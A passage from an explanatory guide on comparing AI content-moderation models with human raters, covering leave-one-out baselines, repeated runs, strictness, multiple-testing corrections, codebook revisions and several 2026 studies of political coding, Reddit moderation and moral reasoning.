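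It is circular to sort the posts into clear and contested using all ten raters' verdicts and then compare the model with the same ten raters. If a post counts as clear only when all ten raters agree, human disagreement on clear posts is zero by definition, and the model can only look worse.

Checking a model only on posts where all the raters agree can make it look less reliable than it is. In the version of the invented data with 5% slips on the 80 clear posts, all ten raters agree on about 48 of those posts. A model that slips as often as the raters do will disagree with them on 5% of the 48, so it seems to show excess divergence although it is exactly as reliable as a rater. This happens because a rater's slip removes a post from the unanimous group, but a model's slip does not.

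A leave-one-out comparison solves the problem. The evaluator sets one rater aside, sorts the posts by the other nine raters' verdicts, and compares the excluded rater and the model with the nine. The evaluator repeats this for every rater and averages the results. On average, the nine agree on about 50 of the 80 posts, and the excluded rater and the model each disagree with them on 5% of these.

### What each combination suggests

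One verdict doesn't show whether the model would answer the same way again, so the evaluator should also run it several times on each post. If a model's verdict differs from its usual one in 10% of runs, five runs will all agree 59% of the time, but 20 runs will all agree only 12% of the time.

| Raters | Model's repeated runs | Likely causes | What to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree | The same dissenting verdict every time | The model misreads the rule or lacks context, or the raters share a mistake | The post itself and the reasons on both sides |
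| Agree | Verdicts vary | The model is unreliable on this kind of post | Similar posts and other wordings of the prompt |
| Split | The same verdict every time | The model follows the majority, or always settles open cases in one direction | Posts on which most raters favor the opposite verdict |
| Split | Verdicts vary | The rule is unclear, the post lacks context or the case is hard | A clearer rule, or the full thread |

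Suppose the model that accepts three gross insults accepts two of them in all 20 runs and the third in only nine. A majority vote over the 20 runs would correct the third but not the other two, which probably contain something the model consistently misunderstands.

How often a model changes its answer between runs depends on both the model and the text. Nakamura and colleagues ran seven small open models ten times on each of 1,400 political texts that three people had also labelled. GPT-OSS 20B changed its answer at least once on 41% of the texts that the people labelled differently and on 11% of the others. For Gemma 3 27B, the figures were 2% and 1% respectively, a difference that could be due to chance.

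Gemma's answers looked much less certain when the researchers reworded the prompt. They tried 64 versions. On the tasks where people agreed more, two randomly chosen versions gave different answers for about 16% of the texts that divided people and 6% of the rest. A model's answer on a contested post can therefore seem certain only because the evaluator kept using the same prompt.

### Strictness, leniency and chance

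If a model is stricter than people, most of its disagreements with them go in the same direction. But counting mistakes in each direction can mislead when one kind of post is more common. Suppose a model makes eight mistakes on the 80 clear posts, flagging six of the 60 harmless posts and accepting two of the 20 insults. It is wrong on 10% of each kind, so it isn't biased toward flagging, even though most of its mistakes are harmless posts it flagged.

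Contested posts are better for detecting a difference in strictness, but they have to include some that most raters judge "no violation". In the invented data, a model that flags all 20 contested posts may be strict or may just follow the majority. Only the strict model would also flag a post that seven of the ten raters accept.

Another check is to compare how often the model and people flag posts. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) applied the moderation policy of the social network Bluesky to 1,000 random posts. Two of the researchers labelled each post, and a third settled their disagreements. GPT-5.6 Terra flagged 58% of the posts that people judged unsafe (its *recall*), but people agreed with only 31% of its flags (its *precision*). Dividing recall by precision gives the number of posts the model flagged for every post that people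 judged unsafe, which was 1.9 for GPT-5.6 Terra and 1.2 for Gemini 3.5 Flash.

GPT-5.6 Terra flagged too many posts but still missed 42% of the unsafe ones, so making it more lenient would probably make it miss more. It seems to separate safe posts from unsafe ones differently than people do. These figures are rough because people judged fewer than 30 of the posts unsafe.

Some of the strictness came from the prompt. Overall, the models flagged posts roughly half as often when given detailed rules as when given short descriptions of each label. Majumdar and colleagues also gave models examples of earlier moderation decisions. When the examples were typical of each label, ten models together wrongly flagged random posts as "rude" 523 times. When the examples were the posts most similar to the one under review, the same models did so 1,247 times, so the choice of examples caused the increase.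 The researchers suspect that similar examples led the models to match surface features such as wording.

An evaluator who searches a model's mistakes for patterns will also find some by chance. Suppose six of the 20 obvious insults are sarcastic, and the three that the model misses are all among those six. If sarcasm made no difference, this would happen only 1.8% of the time. But if the evaluator also checked nine other features, such as length and dialect, each as common as sarcasm, there would be about a 16% chance of finding a pattern this strong in at least one of the ten.

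The Bonferroni correction divides the usual 5% threshold by the number of tests. With ten tests the threshold is 0.5%, and the sarcasm pattern doesn't meet it. Sarcasm could still be the cause, because three mistakes are too few to settle the question. To find out, the evaluator can write pairs of new posts that contain the same insult with and without sarcasm, confirm that raters agree on them, and see whether the model misses more of the sarcastic ones.

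### Political texts that divide people and models

Nakamura and colleagues used held-out coders to study where models and people disagree. They chose one yes-or-no question, such as whether a campaign message attacks an opponent, from each of 14 published political science studies and drew 100 texts per study. Thirteen models, from Mistral 7B (May 2024) to GPT-5.5 (April 2026), answered the questions using the same written codebooks as three human coders. The coders were the researchers, PhD students trained in political science but not for these coding tasks. They didn't discuss difficult texts with one another.

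Agreement among the coders ranged from an alpha of 0.87 for attacks on opponents to −0.02 for emotive language in parliament. The researchers therefore reported the seven tasks with higher agreement separately from the seven with lower agreement.

| | Higher-agreement tasks | Lower-agreement tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha between coders | 0.61 | 0.28 |
| Alpha between a model and the coders, excluding Mistral 7B | 0.47 to 0.64 | 0.29 to 0.44 |
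| Models' agreement with a held-out coder when the other two agree | 89% | 81% |
| Models' agreement with a held-out coder when the other two disagree | 66% | 65% |
| Disagreement between models when all three coders agree | 0.075 | 0.085 |
| Disagreement between models when the coders split | 0.250 | 0.239 |

The fall from 89% to 66% shows that the models disagree with people more often on texts that also divide people. But it doesn't show that those texts were harder for the models, because when coders split, even a model that confidently gives the most common answer will often differ from the held-out coder.

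The last two rows are better evidence because they compare the models with one another and use the coders only to sort the texts. Each figure is roughly the probability that two randomly chosen models give different answers, and it was about three times as high for texts on which the coders disagreed.

The researchers also asked five specialists to label texts from two of the tasks, choosing the ten texts per task on which the models agreed most and the ten on which they agreed least. The specialists agreed with one another 93% of the time on the texts where the models agreed most and 60% of the time on those where the models agreed least. The models' agreement also fell, from 99% to 57%, but that result is circular because the researchers chose the texts by how much the models agreed.

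In another test, 165 crowd workers each labelled 20 texts chosen in the same way, all from one task. They too disagreed more on the texts that split the models, and on those that split the coders. But their answers matched the coders' answers much less often than the models' did.

### Rewriting the rule

If an unclear rule causes disagreement, a clearer version should reduce it. Nakamura and colleagues tested this on one task, which asked whether documents written by American officials during Cold War crises discussed the adversary's domestic politics. They added clearer definitions, said more explicitly what to include and exclude, and explained how to handle mixed passages. The three coders and 13 models then labelled the same texts again.

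Alpha between the coders rose from 0.27 to 0.64. Most recent models also agreed with the coders more than before, and several reached 0.54 to 0.64. Two small models, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B, did worse with the longer instructions.

The coders' improvement probably overstates the effect of the new codebook's text. They had written the codebook and had seen the documents before, so they may have shared an understanding that they didn't write down. The models had only the written instructions, so their improvement is better evidence that the text helped. Crowd workers who used the new codebook also disagreed less with one another than those who used the old one, but they didn't agree significantly more with the coders.

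A forum can use the same experiment to find the cause of a model's excess divergence. If a clearer rule brings the raters closer together and the model closer to them, the old wording was at least partly responsible. If the raters converge and the model doesn't, as with the two small models, the model probably can't apply the rule. The forum should use new raters who had no part in rewriting the rule, and preferably new posts.

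### Reporting a range for contested cases

Some cases stay contested even after someone improves the rule. For these, Nakamura and colleagues propose reporting a range instead of forcing an answer. They estimate the share of texts in a category twice, first counting every contested text as outside it and then as inside it. In the invented data, 20 posts are clear violations and 20 are contested, so violations make up between 20% and 40% of the posts.

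A similar calculation gives a range for a model's error rate. The model in the earlier example accepts three gross insults and answers "violation" on all the contested posts. It is wrong on 3% of posts if the policy team would support it on every contested post, and on 23% if the team would overrule it on all of them.

Reviewing every text to find the contested ones would be expensive. The researchers therefore use disagreement between models as a first guess and correct it with a random sample that people check. The estimated number of contested texts is the sum, over all texts, of

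*Â* + (*S*/*π*)(*A* − *Â*).

Here *Â* is 1 if the models' disagreement suggests that the text is contested, *A* is 1 if people judge it to be contested, and *S* is 1 if people checked it. Each is otherwise 0. The share of texts that people checked is *π*.

Suppose a forum has 10,000 posts, the models disagree on 1,500 of them, and moderators check a random 500. The moderators find 40 contested posts on which the models had agreed, and 15 clear posts on which the models had disagreed. Each checked post represents 20 posts, so the estimate is 1,500 + 20 × (40 − 15) = 2,000 contested posts. The range for the share of violations is then 20 percentage points wide.

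The researchers tried the method on 4,525 passages about climate change from United Nations speeches. The original study had asked which countries present climate change as a security threat. The researchers reviewed 200 passages and judged 24 of them ambiguous. Choosing a different defensible reading of the ambiguous passages could reverse the direction of an estimated difference between groups of countries.

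This is a worst-case calculation. To reach the ends of the range, someone would have to read the ambiguous passages one way for some countries and the opposite way for others, which no consistent reader would do. A wide range therefore shows that the labels alone can't guarantee the original conclusion, but it doesn't show that the conclusion is wrong. The range can be too narrow if the reviewers fail to recognize that a passage is ambiguous.

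### Whether shared difficulty means ambiguity

Nakamura and colleagues conclude that ambiguity in the texts and codebooks is a source of disagreement for both people and models. But people and models might also struggle with the same texts because they are hard. Schoolchildren, for example, give more varied answers to long multiplications than to short ones, even though each multiplication has one right answer.

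The specialists' results count against the version of this objection that attributes the disagreement to a lack of subject knowledge. If that were the cause, specialists should have agreed more than the three coders on the difficult texts, but both groups agreed 60% of the time. This comparison covers only 20 texts, though, and specialists can find a long or badly translated passage as hard to follow as anyone else.

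The rewritten codebook fits both explanations, because clearer instructions can settle a question that was open or make an existing answer easier to find. These experiments also cannot detect mistakes that people and models share, since a text that everyone misreads in the same way counts as clear.

Giving raters more time and the full context should help separate hard cases from ambiguous ones. Raters should converge if a case is merely hard, and continue to disagree if the rule leaves it open. A forum could give 50 of its contested posts to new raters with no time limit, and ask for a reason with each verdict. A few weeks later, it could ask the raters whether they still accept their own reasons, as Weber-Genzel and colleagues did to find human errors. If the forum's policy team has the authority to interpret the rule, it could rule on the posts that still divide raters.

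### Disputes between Reddit moderators

Models can also perform poorly because they lack the information that decided a case. Alipour and colleagues studied 4.3 million decisions to approve or remove content, drawn from five years of moderation logs that 24 Reddit communities had chosen to publish. They called a case disputed if different moderators took opposite actions on it. Disputed cases account for 13.5% of the actions, which the paper reports as one case in seven. Since every dispute involves at least two actions, the share of comments in dispute must be lower, at most about 8%.

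Many of these disputes aren't disagreements between people, because bots took 44% of all the actions, often by searching for keywords. One bot removed a harmless comment about body fat because it contained the word "europoor", which was on a list of racist terms.

Alipour and colleagues give two breakdowns that seem to conflict. In the first, 54% of the disputed actions belong to cases with only human moderators. In the second, 87% of disputes begin with a bot and end with a human, and only 8% begin and end with a human. These can't both describe all disputes, because a dispute without bots has to begin and end with a human. They are consistent if the 87% refers only to disputes that involve a bot, but the researchers don't say so, and elsewhere they attribute 87% of all disputed cases to bots. Disputes purely among people account for about 7% of logged actions if the 87% covers only disputes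 that involve a bot, and at most about 1% if it covers all disputes.

Neither figure is a human baseline. Many undisputed comments may have had only one reviewer, so the absence of a dispute doesn't mean a second would have agreed. Some disputes also aren't about the comment itself. Almost 40% of the comments with a recorded reason entered the log because moderators were reviewing the whole thread.

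The researchers then gave six models 24,000 comments, half of them disputed, along with each community's description and rules. They treated the last logged action as correct. The score below is macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for "approve" and "remove". A coin toss would score at most about 0.5.

| Type of case | Llama 3.3 70B | Gemini Flash | GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undisputed, only human moderators | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
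| Disputed, only human moderators | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.42 |
| Disputed, at least one bot | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| Undisputed, at least one bot | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.39 |

When moderators disagreed with each other, the models did no better than chance. This doesn't show that the models judged badly, because each of these comments had at least one moderator on each side. A model that agreed with the first moderator is scored as wrong if a second moderator reversed the decision. The second moderator had been in the role only 51 days longer on average, which is a weak reason to treat the reversal as correct.

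The models did about as badly on undisputed cases that involved a bot. Bots sometimes remove a comment because the account is new or has a low reputation score, and moderators may remove a whole thread at once. A model given only the comment and the rules doesn't have this information, so its low score in these cases is more likely to come from missing information than from an ambiguous rule. More capable models may do better on the undisputed human decisions, but they would still need the missing information to predict what the bots did.

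### Comparing reasons

A model and a rater may give the same verdict for different reasons, and those reasons may lead them to different verdicts on other posts. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues, 2026) compared people's and models' verdicts and reasons on 500 short moral questions. Three people from a pool of five answered each question, as did three leading models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2) and four open models. For three of the five types of question, people and models also chose their reasons from a fixed list.

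The three leading models matched the human majority on 88 to 89% of the questions, and pairs of people agreed 88% of the time. These figures are not directly comparable, because the first measures agreement with a majority and the second measures agreement between individuals. The models' agreement with individual people could be as low as about 83%, if all their mismatches were on unanimous questions, or as high as about 90%, if all were on questions where the three people disagreed. These models may therefore agree with people somewhat less or slightly more than people agree with one another.

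The kappas aren't comparable either. They are about 0.85 for the leading models and 0.76 for people, though raw agreement is almost the same. The two calculations must have used different levels of chance agreement, about 22% for the models and 51% for people.

The comparison of reasons is fairer because it always pairs one respondent with another. When people could choose several moral principles, Machidon and colleagues measured *Jaccard overlap*, the number of principles both respondents chose divided by the number at least one of them chose. If one person chooses harm and respect and another chooses harm and honesty, the overlap is one third. For reasons that allowed only one choice, the figures are how often two respondents chose the same one.

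| Reasons compared | Two people | A person and a model | Two leading models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principles behind everyday wrongs (overlap) | 0.420 | 0.350 | 0.687 |
| Principles behind duties (overlap) | 0.265 | 0.235 | 0.478 |
| Why an excuse fails or succeeds (agreement) | 0.632 | 0.537 | 0.767 |
| Why someone deserves something (agreement) | 0.727 | 0.648 | 0.760 |

In every row, people's reasons resemble other people's more than they resemble the models', but the gaps are modest and come from only five people with broadly similar Central European backgrounds. The middle column appears to combine the leading models with the open ones, so it doesn't show how closely the leading models' reasons match people's. The leading models clearly resemble one another, so their shared reasons aren't independent confirmation.

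In one question, someone asks, "Aren't you supposed to pay with cash at the toll booth?" and gets the answer, "No because I stole this car." Every person and every model rejected the excuse. Two of the three people called it irrelevant to the duty to pay, while all the models called it morally wrong. Across all the questions about excuses, people most often chose "irrelevant", while models most often chose "morally wrong".

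In another question, a seller claims to deserve a customer's recommendation for having sold them a nice truck. All three people found this reasonable, but the leading models didn't. Machidon and colleagues suggest that the people saw a recommendation as a fair return for good service, while the models required something closer to a formal entitlement. If so, the models apply a stricter standard for what someone deserves, and an evaluator would expect them to reject similar claims about favors between neighbors.

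A model's stated reason may not be what produced its verdict, as the researchers acknowledge. The evaluator can test the reason by changing the case. If the driver's excuse were "No because I like this car", it would still be irrelevant but no longer immoral, so a model that had rejected the original excuse only because theft is wrong might accept this one. A forum could run the same test on the reply about rent control. If the model's stated reason for removing the reply is that it mocks someone's knowledge, the evaluator can delete the question about the economics book and leave the argument. The model should then accept the reply. If the model still removes it, the mockery wasn't the reason, or at least not the only one.

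### Tracing disagreement to particular rules

When raters and models work from a long policy, the evaluator can also ask which rules each of them relied on. Majumdar and colleagues did this with Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 on 1,000 posts that Bluesky had already moderated. Both models had the full policy, which the researchers divided into 177 rules. After each verdict, the model had to quote the rules that supported it.

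The models tended to cite the same rules when they chose the same label for a post. The rank correlation between how often each model cited each rule was 0.82 for those posts and 0.58 for posts they labeled differently. Some of this drop was inevitable, because each label has its own definition, and a model that labels a post "porn" will quote a different definition from one that labels it "sexual". Because the models gave their reasons after their verdicts, they may also have picked rules to justify those verdicts.

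The disagreements over rudeness are more informative. When Gemma 4 called a post rude and Qwen3.5 called it safe, Gemma tended to cite the definition of rudeness and Qwen the exceptions to it. For example, Gemma 4 treated a string of crude insults aimed at a politician as personal attacks, while Qwen3.5 applied the exception for harsh political criticism. The policy should specify whether such insults count as criticism.

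Two of the researchers then judged each disagreement, choosing Gemma 4's decision, Qwen3.5's, both or neither. Their kappa was only 0.27, compared with 0.81 for the original labelling of the posts. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the lower one comes from a different question and covers only posts on which the models disagreed. Even so, two people who knew the policy well often couldn't agree on which model had applied it better.

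When Gemma 4 chose "sexual" and Qwen3.5 chose "porn", the assessors preferred Gemma's decision in 89% of cases, which suggests that Qwen was applying "porn" too broadly. When the choice was between "rude" and "safe", the assessors agreed on the better decision only 40% of the time. Bluesky could reduce the first kind of disagreement by correcting or replacing Qwen. To reduce the second, it would first have to decide what it wants the rule on rudeness to mean.
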